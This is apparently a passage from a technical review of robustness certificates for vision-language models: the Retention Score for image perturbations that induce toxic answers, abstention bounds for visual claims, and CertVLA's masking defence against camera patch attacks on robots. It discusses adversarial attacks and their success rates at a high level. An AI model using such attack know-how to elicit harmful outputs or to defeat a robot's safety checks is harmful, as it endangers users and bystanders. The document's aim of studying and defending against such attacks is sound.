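Li, Chen and Ho, in *Retention Score* (2025), try to get a worst-case guarantee from an average. They start with an image and use an image generator to produce many similar ones. The vision-language model answers a set of prompts about each, and a judge estimates the probability that an answer is toxic. Each pair of image and prompt then gets a score:

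score = √(π/2) × max( P(not toxic) − P(toxic), 0 )

The Retention Score is the average over all pairs. They prove that, as the number of generated images approaches infinity, changing the original image by an L2 distance smaller than this score cannot make a toxic answer more likely than a non-toxic one for any prompt that was safe to begin with.

The largest possible score is √(π/2), or about 1.25, so no model can get a larger radius than that, however safe it is. In a 224 by 224 image, an L2 ball of that size doesn't even cover a change of 1/255 to every value. GPT-4V scored 1.21, and Gemini Pro Vision scored between 0.25 with its safety filter off and 1.25 with the filter at its strictest. (They counted every blocked request as having zero toxicity.)

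The guarantee is also doubtful for the original model. Like random noise, the generator would almost never sample from a tiny region of images that lead to toxic answers, so the score could stay near 1.25 even with such a region right next to the original image. The theorem can hold only if its assumptions rule out such regions. Averaging over prompts causes a similar problem. If one prompt scores 1.2 and another scores 0, the average is 0.6, and the theorem gives both a radius of 0.6, although the second has no margin. The theorem also describes the score over infinitely many images, so a score computed from 100 has no stated error probability, unlike a Clopper–Pearson interval.

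As a quick measure for comparing models, the score has some support. Li and colleagues attacked three open models with changes of up to 16/255, and the order matched:

| Model | Average score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.58 | 42.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 0.51 | 50.0% |
| LLaVA | 0.24 | 58.4% |

The three models with higher scores had lower attack success, but three models would fall in that order by chance one time in six. The pattern also failed within LLaVA, where pictures of men had both the lowest score and the lowest attack success of the four groups of faces tested. The score's main advantage is speed, since computing it took up to 30 times less time than running an attack.

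### Newer models and robots

*Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) applies Clopper–Pearson bounds to LLaVA-1.5-7B and a newer Qwen3-VL model, using real photographs. The models judge simple claims, such as whether an object is present or stands to the left of another, and existing human annotations supply the correct answers. The system accepts a claim only if the model's score for it is high enough. The bound limits the error rate among accepted claims, so the system can meet a strict limit by abstaining more often. Choosing the best of many thresholds would make the bound too optimistic, so one version corrects for this and has a valid guarantee. A second version skips the correction to accept more claims, which makes its guarantee slightly too optimistic.

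*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines a statistical guarantee for a robot's ordinary runs with a worst-case guarantee against an attacker who places a patch in the camera's view. The patch can show anything but must fit inside a square of a known size. The program has a fixed set of masks, each of which hides one region of the image, and at least one of them covers the patch wherever it is. The program applies one mask and computes the robot's action. It then adds a second mask, trying every mask in turn, and accepts the action only if it stays nearly the same each time. One of those second masks hides the patch completely, so an accepted action must be close to the one the robot would have chosen from an unattacked image with the same two regions hidden.

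The statistical part sets the tolerance for how close the actions must be. Lu and colleagues record how much the actions vary in runs without an attack and choose the tolerance so that a new run of the same kind passes every check with a probability of, for example, at least 90%. With 99 recorded runs, the tolerance is the 90th smallest value. The 90% is an average over ordinary runs and doesn't apply under attack, when a patch may well make the checks fail. If they fail, the robot's action has no certificate, and someone has to decide whether the robot should stop.

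If the checks pass, the guarantee holds for every patch of the permitted size. But it only ensures that the action is consistent with what the model would have done with parts of the picture hidden. If the masks also hide a person's hand, both that action and the accepted one may be dangerous. Lu and colleagues' proof that the robot completes its task also assumes that it would succeed with those regions hidden. The checks can also be slow, since one decision with 36 masks could take more than 1,300 runs of the model, although the program saves time by rejecting an action at the first failed check.
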